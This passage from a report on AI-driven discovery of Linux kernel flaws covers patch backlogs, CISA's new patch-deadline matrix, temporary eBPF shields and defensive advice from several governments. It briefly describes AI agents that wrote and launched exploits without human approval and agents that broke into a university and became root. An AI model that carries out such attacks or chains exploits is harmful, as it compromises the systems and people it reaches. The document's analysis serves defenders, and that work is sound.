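Kernel maintainers have also removed flaws without looking for them, by deleting old code. Earlier this year they removed a batch of old drivers and all the code for ISDN, an old type of digital phone line, which had contained dozens of CVEs. This is probably the easiest fix, as long as nobody still needs the code.

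### Glasswing's backlog

Counts of the flaws Anthropic's Project Glasswing has found range from a few thousand to 129,000. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported the highest count in October. That count covers verified flaws and presumably includes those in the participants' own private software. The table gives the figures for open-source software.

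| Date in 2026 | What the source counted | Number | Fixed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Flaws reported to 281 projects | 1,596 | 97 | Openwall (2026), quoting Anthropic |
| September | All findings in Anthropic's public ledger | 26,153 | 202 | VulnCheck |
| 9 November | All findings in the ledger | 37,966 | 217 | VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) |
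| 30 November | Flaws identified in 680 projects | 5,087 | 629 | EconoTimes |

The first and last rows probably both count flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. If so, Anthropic reported about 18 flaws a day between those dates and confirmed fewer than three fixes a day. The number of flaws without a fix grew from about 1,500 to about 4,460, even though the share with a fix rose from 6% to 12%.

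It's unclear why the last row has almost three times as many fixes as VulnCheck counted three weeks earlier. Developers may have fixed hundreds of flaws in those weeks, or Anthropic may have been slow to update the ledger. Maintainers sometimes release a fix without publishing an advisory, so all of these counts may be too low.

Most of the flaws in the ledger were unfixed because nobody had told the maintainers about them. In September, VulnCheck found that only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer. *Project Glasswing* (skybrian, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation from May that the bottleneck is the human capacity to check and report flaws and to design and deploy patches. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they needed time to design fixes.

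In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier (2026) found "something fishy" in the early data, partly because developers had patched almost nothing. Having so few patches is weak evidence that the flaws aren't real, since the project was only weeks old and most of its findings were waiting for a person to check them. Schneier's complaint that Anthropic withholds the details is harder to answer. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are real, but curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports, according to VulnCheck. Curl is unusually well audited, so a larger share of the reports about it should be false, but a gap that large suggests that Anthropic and maintainers disagree about what counts as a vulnerability.

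Patch the Planet has worked on a smaller scale and given maintainers more help. By June its engineers had found hundreds of issues in 19 projects and merged dozens of patches. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, fixed their issues almost immediately, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Patch the Planet's engineers check the reports and help write the fixes, taking on some of the work that Glasswing's reports leave to maintainers. However, the programme can grow only as fast as it can find such engineers.

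### What happened to the 948 kernel flaws

After its October run, OpenAI reported 304 serious flaws to the kernel's developers, with a draft fix for each. Within ten days, developers had patched or were working on patches for more than 100 flaws. About 300 of the 948 flaws were already under public discussion, a share Fadilpašić (2026) gives as a third in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*.

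The flaws under public discussion may be the most urgent, because an attacker can read about them too. Developers often discuss a crash, or a patch for it, without realising that an attacker could use the flaw to gain root. But an attacker with a capable model could test each flaw to find out which ones allow this, much as OpenAI's system did.

At 100 flaws every ten days, developers would need about 95 days to fix all 948, slightly longer than the software industry's usual deadline. According to Anthropic, researchers by convention publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Anthropic plans to shorten the deadline to 30 days for high and critical flaws from January 2027, EconoTimes reports. At the same pace, developers would fix about 300 flaws in 30 days, nearly as many as the 304 serious ones.

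The 95 days are only an illustration, though. The 100 flaws include some that developers hadn't finished patching, and developers may have started with the easiest or most urgent ones. The pace could also rise, since different people maintain different parts of the kernel and can work in parallel. Developers now fix nearly 2,000 CVEs per kernel version, about twice the 948. If a new version comes out every nine or ten weeks, that is about 30 fixes a day. Most of those other CVEs are less serious, however, and perhaps simpler to fix.

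The calculation also assumes that nobody finds any more flaws. If developers fix ten a day and new searches add five, the backlog takes 190 days to clear instead of 95. If new searches add ten a day, the backlog never shrinks. Even after 95 days, the fixes would only be in the main kernel source and would still need to be packaged and installed.

Kroah-Hartman thinks many organisations aren't ready for that last step. When a batch of 432 kernel CVEs came up in July on a security mailing list, he replied that companies were finally realising they had to rethink how they update all their systems, which they had "woefully ignored". In the same discussion, Jan Schaumann listed always running the latest kernel everywhere as one possible response. Organisations that do this don't have to judge each CVE, but they have to accept frequent restarts and the occasional update that breaks something.

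### Can AI write the fixes?

It's easy to test whether a draft fix stops a known exploit, because anyone can run the exploit again. It's harder to show that the fix removes the underlying mistake without causing a new one. Fixes for Fragnesia and Dirty Frag fell short in these ways, and nobody has blamed AI for those faulty fixes. AI-written fixes therefore don't have to be perfect to be useful, but many quick fixes could create new flaws if nobody reviews them properly.

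Even after a person has checked OpenAI's draft patches, the kernel's maintainers have to understand each one before they accept it, because they will be responsible for the code long after OpenAI has moved on. If a maintainer needs an hour to write a fix and 40 minutes to review someone else's, a good draft saves only 20 minutes. If the maintainer rejects the draft, the review adds 40 minutes to the hour needed to write the fix.

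A recent case unrelated to security shows how much work an AI's draft can leave for people. Lorenzo Stoakes, a Linux developer at the chip company Arm, used AI to find and remove delays in building the kernel, the process that turns its source code into a program. Linux Magazine's *AI Fixes Linux Bottlenecks Using “Hideous” Code* reports that full builds became up to 36% faster, but the AI's code needed a lot of work. It was useful because an expert was willing to clean it up. Security fixes are often much smaller, which should make them easier to review.

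The most useful measure would be the share of AI-drafted fixes that maintainers accept with few changes, compared with the share for human drafts. OpenAI's count of more than 100 flaws doesn't measure this, because developers may have rewritten many of the drafts. On the present evidence, AI-written fixes save some work in drafting, which probably wasn't the slowest stage.

### Temporary shields

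In November 2026 OpenAI and the network company Cisco released Shirudo, a free tool that protects Linux machines while they wait for a patch. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool* (2026) explains that Shirudo uses an AI agent to reproduce the attack and write a shield, a small program that blocks the behaviour the attack depends on. The shield can run inside the kernel through eBPF, a Linux feature for loading small, restricted programs without changing the kernel or restarting the machine.

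Before approving the shield, the operator can watch what it would have blocked to see whether it would interfere with legitimate work. Shirudo checks a digital signature before it loads the shield, so an attacker can't easily substitute a malicious one. The shield is retired once the real patch is in place.

This could shorten two of the slowest steps, because a machine wouldn't have to wait for its distribution to release a package or for a convenient time to restart. It might be especially useful for flaws like the 300 that people were already discussing in public, which defenders know about but may not have a package to fix.

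There is still limited evidence that such shields work. In one controlled experiment, a shield written by OpenAI's programming tool Codex blocked an attack on a flaw called Java4Shell. The name suggests a flaw in Java software rather than in the kernel, and kernel flaws may be harder to shield. Programs can often reach the same part of the kernel in several ways, so a shield that blocks one way may leave others open, as the first Fragnesia patch did. A shield that blocks too much could stop a service the business depends on.

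Shields also can't protect against flaws that only the attacker knows about, because the agent needs a known flaw to work from. Attackers who get a copy of a shield may be able to work out the flaw from what it blocks, just as they can from a patch. Organisations that are slow to install patches may be equally slow to install Shirudo. Shirudo therefore looks more promising for well-run companies with servers that are hard to restart than for neglected machines.

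### Will the old flaws run out?

The hopeful view is that the kernel contains a limited number of old flaws. Defenders can search the code with the best models before most attackers have them, and attackers can no longer use a fixed flaw on an updated machine. OpenAI's title for its report on the kernel run, *A thousand fewer paths to root*, reflects this hope.

Many of the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found were 10 or 20 years old, and the oldest was 27, according to Anthropic. This suggests that much of what AI is finding now built up over decades, when nobody could search so thoroughly. AI can also catch new mistakes early. OpenAI found five exploitable flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and developers fixed three of them within days of their introduction, probably before they reached most users.

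The opposing view is that the supply of flaws never ends, because programmers keep writing new code. Suppose a program has 5,000 exploitable flaws, each round of searching finds and fixes half of them, and programmers add 500 new ones between rounds. The total falls to 3,000, then 2,000, then 1,500, and eventually settles at 1,000, where each round removes as many flaws as programmers add. If each search found 90% of the flaws instead, the total would settle at about 560. But if programmers used AI to catch nine out of ten new flaws before release, it would settle at about 100, even if each search found only half. Checking new code may therefore matter more in the long run than clearing out old flaws, though all these numbers are invented.

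Neither kind of search helps a machine that nobody updates. Many routers, cameras and industrial devices run Linux, and some will never get another patch. Every published fix makes things slightly worse for their owners, because attackers can learn from it about a flaw that the device will always have. Owners who install updates slowly face the same problem until they install the fix. Attackers could therefore have plenty of targets even if the current version of the kernel had no known flaws.

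On machines that do get updates, defenders' fixes will destroy many of the exploits that attackers are saving if separate searchers usually find the same flaws, but few if they rarely do. The 300 flaws under public discussion suggest a good deal of overlap, as does the PHP case, in which the security company Wiz independently found the flaws. In May, two days before the Pwn2Own contest, Mozilla fixed a Firefox flaw that OpenAI had found, and five of the six Firefox entrants withdrew. Several teams may have relied on that flaw, although OpenAI doesn't say that they did.

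Anthropic has marked only 1,654 of the 37,966 findings in Glasswing's ledger (4.4%) as duplicates, which seems to suggest the opposite. But it had marked just two in September, so it has evidently only begun to look for them. If it has looked only among the 7,349 findings it has made public, the share is 23%.

Researchers can also use overlap to estimate how many flaws remain, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If one search finds 948 flaws, another finds 600 and 300 are on both lists, the estimated total is 948 × 600 ÷ 300, or about 1,900. The 600 is made up, because there's no public count of the exploitable flaws that others have found in the same code. But if others had already noticed a third of OpenAI's flaws, they had probably noticed about a third of all such flaws in that code. The true share is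 lower if some flaws are easier for everyone to find, because both searches then tend to miss the same hard ones.

The other way to settle the dispute is to see whether repeated searches find fewer flaws. So far they have found more. OpenAI's models had produced 24 root exploits for the Linux kernel by June, well before the larger runs of July and October. Firefox shows a similar pattern. Mozilla fixed flaws found by Claude Opus 4.6 in version 148, and two versions later it shipped 271 fixes, compared with about 25 in a normal release, according to *AI Found 10,000 Flaws. Can You Patch Them?*

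These results don't refute the hopeful view, because each search used a stronger model or a larger budget than the last. A better test would be to fix everything one model finds and then run the same model over the same code again. If it finds few new flaws, and a stronger model finds only a few more, the supply of undiscovered flaws is running low. No such test of the kernel appears to be public.

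Curl may be the program that comes closest to having no flaws left for current AI models to find, since Mythos Preview found so little there after other AI tools had searched it. Later reports identified more flaws, but the maintainers rejected over half of those that Anthropic published. Defenders can therefore probably find nearly all the flaws that current models can detect in a small, stable and carefully maintained program. The Linux kernel has about 200 times as much code as curl, and its developers change it constantly, so it will take much longer to reach that point, if it ever does.

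## How should defenders revise their threat models and patch deadlines?

Defenders who can't install every fix at once have to decide which ones come first. On 10 June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, changed its rules for this in a binding directive to civilian federal agencies. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets a three-day deadline for the most dangerous flaws and lets agencies leave many others until they next upgrade the machine. The directive gives AI as one of the reasons for the change, because attackers who use it may need even less time to exploit a flaw after the patch comes out.

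### Four questions and a deadline

An agency's deadline depends on four things: whether strangers can reach the machine over a public network such as the internet, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether an attacker can automate every step needed to exploit it, and whether the attacker gains total or only partial control. CISA publishes the last three for every CVE, so the agency only has to know which of its machines are exposed.

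CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* gives a deadline for each of the 16 combinations of answers. "Check" means that the agency must also look for signs that an intruder has already broken in.

| Machine exposed? | Attack automatable? | Control gained | Flaw not in KEV catalog | Flaw in KEV catalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next upgrade | 14 days |
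| No | No | Total | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days and check |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days and check |

If total control counts as a "yes", any flaw with at least three yeses gets a three-day deadline. A KEV listing has the most influence, since it guarantees a deadline of 14 days or less regardless of the other answers. Total control by itself does not change the deadline, which matters for kernel flaws because they usually give an attacker total control.

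The check for earlier compromise is new to some agencies. CISA gave the reason in a press release quoted in The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*: "Applying a patch generally does not evict a threat actor". An intruder who gained root access before the patch may have created an account that the patch won't remove.

Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises CISA's recommended timetable, which starts when a flaw enters the KEV catalog. Within two hours, the agency determines whether it must do the check. During the first day it saves evidence, including anything held only in memory, and then installs the patch. It analyses the evidence on the second day and finishes a report by the end of the third. The order matters for kernel flaws because the patch usually requires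 a restart, which wipes the memory. Copy Fail altered only the copy of a file in memory, so an administrator who installed the fix before saving the memory could destroy the evidence.

The deadlines take effect on 7 December 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They don't apply to national security systems. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use, is making matching rules mandatory from the same date, so the directive will also affect some private companies (FedRAMP, 2026).

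### Is three days realistic?

CISA tested the scheme on data from one large agency. CyberScoop reports that only 1% of the flaws fell into the three-day tier and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. That leaves about 39% for the 14-day and 60-day tiers. The test is the main evidence that the directive could reduce work overall.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from one agency, which CISA hasn't named, and others may have more exposed machines or older software. For an agency with 200,000 unpatched cases, counting each flaw on each machine separately, 1% would still mean closing 2,000 cases in three days, although one update may close many of them. The test also came before the summer, when the number of newly published flaws kept rising.

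Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them today. His doubts are reasonable, because organisations took a median of 43 days to fix the KEV flaws that they fully fixed in 2025. Meeting a three-day deadline would mean fixing the most urgent flaws about fourteen times faster.

### A kernel flaw on two machines

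Suppose developers publish a fix for a Linux kernel flaw that lets any ordinary user become root and so gain total control. CERT/CC's automation question is whether an attacker can reliably automate the first four steps of the kill chain, from reconnaissance to exploitation. An attacker needs a foothold on the system before using a local flaw, so an assessor would probably answer no.

On an internal payroll server, the flaw can wait for the next upgrade. If it enters the KEV catalog, the agency has 14 days.

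On a cloud host that runs strangers' code in containers, the deadline is 14 days even before the vulnerability is listed in KEV. CERT/CC counts a machine as exposed if "untrusted entities" can reach it over a public network, and that term surely covers a customer who signed up online with a credit card. After a KEV listing, the deadline drops to three days and the agency must do the check.

Copy Fail entered the catalog on 1 May, and CISA gave agencies until 15 May to fix it under the previous directive, according to CyberInsider. The new matrix would have required a fix on shared hosts by 4 May but left the deadline for internal servers at 15 May.

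On 27 August, CISA added Frag Gap, another kernel flaw that gives ordinary users root access, to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and set the shorter deadline, 30 August (Security NEXT, *米当局、悪用カタログにLinux脆弱性など3件を追加*, 2026). The matrix sets this deadline for an exposed host, but for an internal server only if CISA considers the attack automatable.

That answer makes a large difference:

| Machine | Not automatable: before KEV listing | Not automatable: after | Automatable: before KEV listing | Automatable: after |
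|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal server | Next upgrade | 14 days | 60 days | 3 days and check |
| Host that runs strangers' code | 14 days | 3 days and check | 3 days | 3 days and check |

AI is making it harder to justify answering "no" when assessing whether attackers can automate the exploitation of a flaw. The exploit_agent program wrote and launched exploits without human approval, and the agents in the university campaign gained access on their own and later became root. If an agent can reliably log in with a stolen password and then run a kernel exploit, an attacker has automated all the steps. CISA may therefore need to revise its earlier answers as well as score new flaws.

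Asking whether a machine is publicly exposed also works poorly for local flaws. A university server that accepts logins only from the campus network isn't publicly exposed, yet thousands of students can run code on it. For a local kernel flaw, defenders would do better to ask who can run code on the machine, including anyone likely to get in with a stolen password.

### Flaws that are dangerous together

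The matrix scores each flaw by itself, which can understate the danger of a chain. Suppose an exposed host has two kernel flaws. One reveals where the kernel sits in memory, and the other lets an attacker change memory but not find the right place to change. If each counts as partial control, the agency has 60 days to fix each one. But an attacker who combines them becomes root, and a single flaw with that effect would have a 14-day deadline, 46 days sooner.

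Attackers do exploit flaws that have only partial effects. *Organizations Warned of 3 Exploited Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that on 18 September CISA listed three exploited kernel flaws that could let attackers read memory, change memory or take a machine offline. CISA told agencies to look for signs of compromise as well as install the fixes, according to *米当局、「Linuxカーネル」の脆弱性3件を悪用リストに追加* (Security NEXT, 2026). The listings don't establish that anyone combined the three flaws.

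CISA added Fragnesia to its catalog on 28 October. According to FORSMILE's *【緊急】Linuxカーネル「Fragnesia」CVE-2026-46300* (2026), the entry describes how an attacker could chain Fragnesia with two PHP flaws to run commands on a web server as root, but it doesn't report that any attacker has done so. DiMolfetta reports in *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (2026) that agencies had only until Thursday of that same week to fix exploited PHP flaws that could give hackers control of web servers without a password.

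Fragnesia had been public for 168 days by then. The matrix would have set a 14-day deadline in May for patching it on an exposed web server, long before the PHP flaws supplied a way in. This is an advantage over a plain severity score, because a local flaw is more urgent on a machine that outsiders can reach. But an internal server could have stayed vulnerable for all 168 days without missing a deadline. An intruder who broke into the web server and moved to the internal one could have found it unpatched.

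Fixing any one flaw in a chain stops the attack if attackers have no substitute for that flaw. In that case, perhaps only one of the three flaws in a chain is urgent, which is a good argument against treating every minor flaw as part of a chain. But attackers with ten flaws that reveal memory and ten that change it can make 100 different pairs, and a defender who fixes nine of the flaws that reveal memory still leaves them ten pairs. OpenAI's October run alone produced 291 demonstrations that leaked information from the kernel, so attackers with a similar system would have plenty of substitutes.

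Scoring flaws one at a time therefore understates the danger of kernel flaws, but defenders don't have to score every combination. A kernel update normally includes all the earlier fixes, so defenders only have to decide when to install it. It makes sense to give the whole update the shortest deadline of any flaw it fixes. If each fix had an independent 1% chance of belonging in the three-day tier, an update with 100 fixes would have a 63% chance of containing at least one that does. CISA's 1% covers all kinds of software and may be wrong for the kernel, but the argument holds for any update that combines many fixes.

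### What other governments advise

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in May of a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI exposes flaws that have built up over decades. According to Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*, it advises organisations to start with internet-facing systems at the edge of the network, then move on to cloud systems and finally those on their own premises. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* summarises the approach as "update by default", with exceptions for safety-critical systems. Where automatic updates aren't available, the NCSC recommends SSVC, the decision method behind the table that CERT/CC made for CISA.

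Australia went further on 9 April, when the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) told organisations to adopt a "patch every day mentality" and to consider installing all patches, whatever their severity. It said that attackers can chain minor flaws, and that the people who assign severity ratings may not keep up with the number of new flaws.

Singapore's advice is closer to a conventional ranking. CSA Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts critical and high-severity flaws on internet-facing machines first and recommends faster patching of such flaws elsewhere. It also recommends dividing networks into segments so that an intruder can't move easily from one machine to another.

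NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) puts more emphasis on what happens when patching fails. It tells organisations to assume that attackers will compromise them, because zero-days are hard to prevent and AI leaves less time to patch known flaws. In a joint statement on 22 June, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) also advised organisations to assume breaches will occur and to focus on containing them quickly.

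All of these agencies want exposed systems fixed first, but they disagree about minor flaws. Australia would patch them every day if possible, while CISA would let most of them wait. Australia's rule is better for the Linux kernel, where one update and one restart fix hundreds of flaws, so skipping the minor ones saves no work. CISA's approach is better for an organisation with thousands of separate programs, each with its own update to test, because time spent on a minor flaw in one program delays an urgent fix in another.

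### The older assumptions, revised

Threat assessors used to rely on four rules of thumb about kernel flaws. Each is still partly true but now needs narrowing. The confidence levels below are highest where several independent sources agree and lower where the evidence comes from tests rather than real attacks.

| Older assumption | Revised version | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working kernel exploits are scarce because experts are scarce | An attacker with a strong model and a few thousand dollars may have a local exploit for a standard Linux system | OpenAI exploited 948 flaws at about $1,280 each, though few of the exploits worked on a hardened system | High for the strongest models; moderate for open-weight ones |
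| Most attackers lack the resources to chain flaws | A competent attacker can use AI to combine flaws, so a minor flaw may supply the missing step | Claude Mythos Preview's kernel chains; XBOW's Chrome chain | Moderate; no known attack has used a kernel chain built with AI |
| A local flaw is less urgent than a remote one | A local flaw is urgent wherever strangers can run code or an intruder is likely to get in | Attackers' use of Copy Fail; KEV listings for Frag Gap and Fragnesia | High for shared hosts; moderate for internal servers |
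| Defenders have weeks to act after a patch | An exploit may exist within days of a public fix, although most flaws never face a known attack | Copy Fail's public exploit within a day; Epoch AI's Firefox attacks; VulnCheck's median of 80 days | High that exploits can come this fast; low that attacks usually do |

In April, Mythos Preview failed to turn any of its remote kernel flaws into a working exploit, so it was fair to assume then that kernel flaws couldn't give an attacker a way in from outside. By October, Anthropic had exploited a kernel networking flaw to run commands as root on servers that use MPTCP, an extension that lets one connection run over several network paths. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, according to The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026). It affects a limited set of servers, but it is a good reason not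 to base a threat model on the scarcity of remote kernel exploits.

These revisions also change which defences are worth paying for. Suppose an intruder has a 10% chance each year of getting an ordinary account on a company's important server, and one in ten such intruders could become root. The yearly risk of losing the whole server is 1%. If the share who can become root rises to eight in ten, the risk rises to 8%. Halving the chance that an intruder gets an account would then cut the risk by four percentage points instead of half a point. Strengthening logins and removing unused accounts are therefore worth more than before, even though they don't fix kernel vulnerabilities.

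The Five Eyes agencies warn that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated in months. A company that reviews its threat model every January could have missed the whole change between Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's October run. It would be more sensible to review the threat model every three months and after any major model release.

### Restarts and separate kernels

Many companies could fix kernel flaws sooner by restarting their servers more often. If a company restarts its servers every 30 days, a fix that arrives at a random time waits 15 days on average. With weekly restarts, the average is three and a half days, but some fixes still wait seven, so a company with a three-day deadline also needs an emergency restart procedure. If ten servers share the work and each takes ten minutes to restart, the company can restart them one at a time in less than two hours without taking the service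 offline.

Live patching, or hot patching, updates the running kernel without a restart. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* reports that the British agency recommends it alongside automatic updates. But suppliers usually make live patches only for selected serious flaws, so minor flaws that attackers could use in an exploit chain may remain until the next full update. Live patching is therefore a good way to delay a restart for a few days or weeks, but it doesn't remove the need for one.

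Separate kernels limit the damage from a flaw that nobody has fixed. Containers on the same machine share a kernel, so one exploit can expose every customer there. In 2026 CISA added a container escape from 2022 to the KEV catalog, SC Media reports, so such old flaws remain useful to attackers. A virtual machine behaves like a complete computer inside another one and has its own kernel. If each customer gets one, a customer who becomes root controls only their own virtual machine.

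The attacker then needs another flaw, in the software that keeps the virtual machines apart. This makes an attack harder but not impossible. OpenAI's system once attacked a flaw in QEMU, which is software of this type. Virtual machines also use more memory than containers. The extra memory is easier to justify for separating customers who have no reason to trust each other than for separating two programs that belong to the same team.

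### Fewer components and better detection

A machine is safer if it doesn't load kernel features it never uses. Google's hardened setup stopped about 98% of OpenAI's root exploits without Google needing to know about the individual flaws. An ordinary company probably can't remove as many features as Google does, because its programs need more of them, but removing far fewer would still be worthwhile.

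NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* gives similar advice for whole systems, recommending that defenders uninstall unused applications, disable unused services and accounts, and divide the network into segments. Settings tend to loosen over time as administrators switch things back on to solve problems, so NCSC New Zealand's *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI* recommends regular or automatic checks that machines still match their approved configuration.

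Detection has to work even when defenders don't know which flaw the intruder used. Suspicious signs include an ordinary program suddenly gaining root permissions, a web server starting to read payroll files, and a machine crashing for no clear reason. Defenders should send logs to another machine immediately, because an intruder with root can delete the local ones. CSA Singapore also suggests watching for attacks that progress faster than a human operator could manage.

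In the September attack on a university, for example, the AI agents spent hours guessing passwords before they found their zero-day. An alarm for repeated failed logins could have caught them even if no one knew about the flaw they later found. A careful attacker would be harder to detect, and there is little direct evidence yet of how well detection works against the strongest models.

False alarms limit what detection can achieve. If each of a company's 1,000 servers produces one false alarm a month, staff must check about 33 a day. At half an hour each, that takes more than 16 hours, or two people working full time every day. AI can help sort the alarms, but defenders also need permission to act on them quickly. ASD (2026) suggests that boards ask whether their organisation could still detect and respond to an attack that took hours instead of days.

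### Do rushed updates do more harm than good?

An update can break the system it is meant to protect, so delaying it for testing can make sense if the expected cost of an outage exceeds that of an attack during the delay. Suppose a kernel update has a 1% chance of causing an outage that costs $100,000, while an intrusion would cost $2 million. Installing the update untested has an expected cost of $1,000. Even if two weeks of testing would catch every problem, the delay is worthwhile only if the chance of an intrusion through the flaw during that time is below 0.05%, or one in 2,000. The chance is probably higher than that on an exposed server when a public exploit exists, but it may well be lower on an isolated machine.

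Testing also doesn't have to take two weeks. A company could update one server in twenty on the first day, watch for problems, and update the rest over the next two days. ASD advises organisations to reconsider how much testing they require before installing patches, and CSA Singapore suggests testing compatibility in advance in an isolated environment.

Quick fixes sometimes contain security mistakes, as when a fix for Dirty Frag made Fragnesia exploitable. But administrators who installed that fix quickly were hardly worse off than those who waited, because it mostly replaced one way for attackers to become root with another.

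Automatic updates carry another risk, because an attacker who takes over a popular open-source package can send malicious code to everyone who installs the next version. NCSC New Zealand mentions Shai-Hulud, malware that compromised major packages in this way. A short delay can be sensible for a programming library maintained by one volunteer, unless the update fixes a flaw that attackers are already using. A delay makes less sense for a signed kernel update from a major distribution, which the distribution has already tested.

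### When there is nothing to install

A three-day deadline assumes that a patch or another remedy already exists, as the law firm Wiley Rein points out in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). The firm calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the guidance doesn't address flaws that attackers are exploiting before CISA adds them to the KEV catalog.

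Ubuntu and Red Hat had no fix for the kernel networking flaw when The Hacker News reported on it in October. If CISA judged such a flaw automatable, an agency would have to fix an exposed server within three days, even with no patched package available to install.

Inside Privacy explains that the directive's deadlines change with the facts, so taking a machine off the internet can give an agency more time. For an automatable flaw that gives total control and isn't in the KEV catalog, the deadline would move from three days to 60. Agencies can also switch off the vulnerable feature or use a temporary shield of the kind OpenAI and Cisco have developed. A public website can't go offline for weeks, though, so its owner may have to accept the risk and watch the server closely.

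The delay before a KEV listing is harder to fix, because somebody has to notice an attack before CISA can list the flaw. Agencies could shorten the delay by treating a kernel flaw as already listed once it has a reliable public exploit. On an internal server, the deadline would then be 14 days rather than the next upgrade. This would create extra work for flaws that nobody later attacks, but for the kernel that work is often just an earlier restart.

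### Small organisations and industrial equipment

The directive binds only federal agencies, and some of them lack cybersecurity experts. CISA has offered to help those agencies check for earlier compromise. Wiley Rein worries that companies will mistake the deadlines for a schedule that everyone should follow. A dentist's office with two computers and no technical staff, for example, can't produce a forensic report in 72 hours.

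Small organisations can still get much of the benefit with fewer decisions if they turn on automatic updates, restart machines overnight and take systems off the public internet when they don't need to be there. ASD also suggests using reputable cloud services, so that the provider does the patching. This concentrates risk, since one flaw at a large provider can affect thousands of customers, but a good provider will usually patch faster than an office without technical staff. A later ASD update says organisations don't need the most advanced models to improve their defences, because widely available AI tools can achieve strong results if people set them up well and verify the output.

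Industrial equipment is harder to patch quickly. A factory may be able to stop its machines only a few times a year, and a faulty update to a chemical plant's controls could injure people. The NCSC's exception for safety-critical systems is therefore justified, but it doesn't protect those systems from attackers. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports the agency's warning that some old technology may no longer be viable if its owners can't secure it.

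Until owners replace the equipment, they can limit who can reach it. NCSC New Zealand names industrial systems among those that most need to come off the internet. Separating the equipment from the office network also helps. This often stopped Mythos Preview in the UK tests, although newer models may do better. An owner who can't patch a controller for ten years should assume that anyone who reaches it can take it over, and keep a way to run or safely stop the plant by hand.
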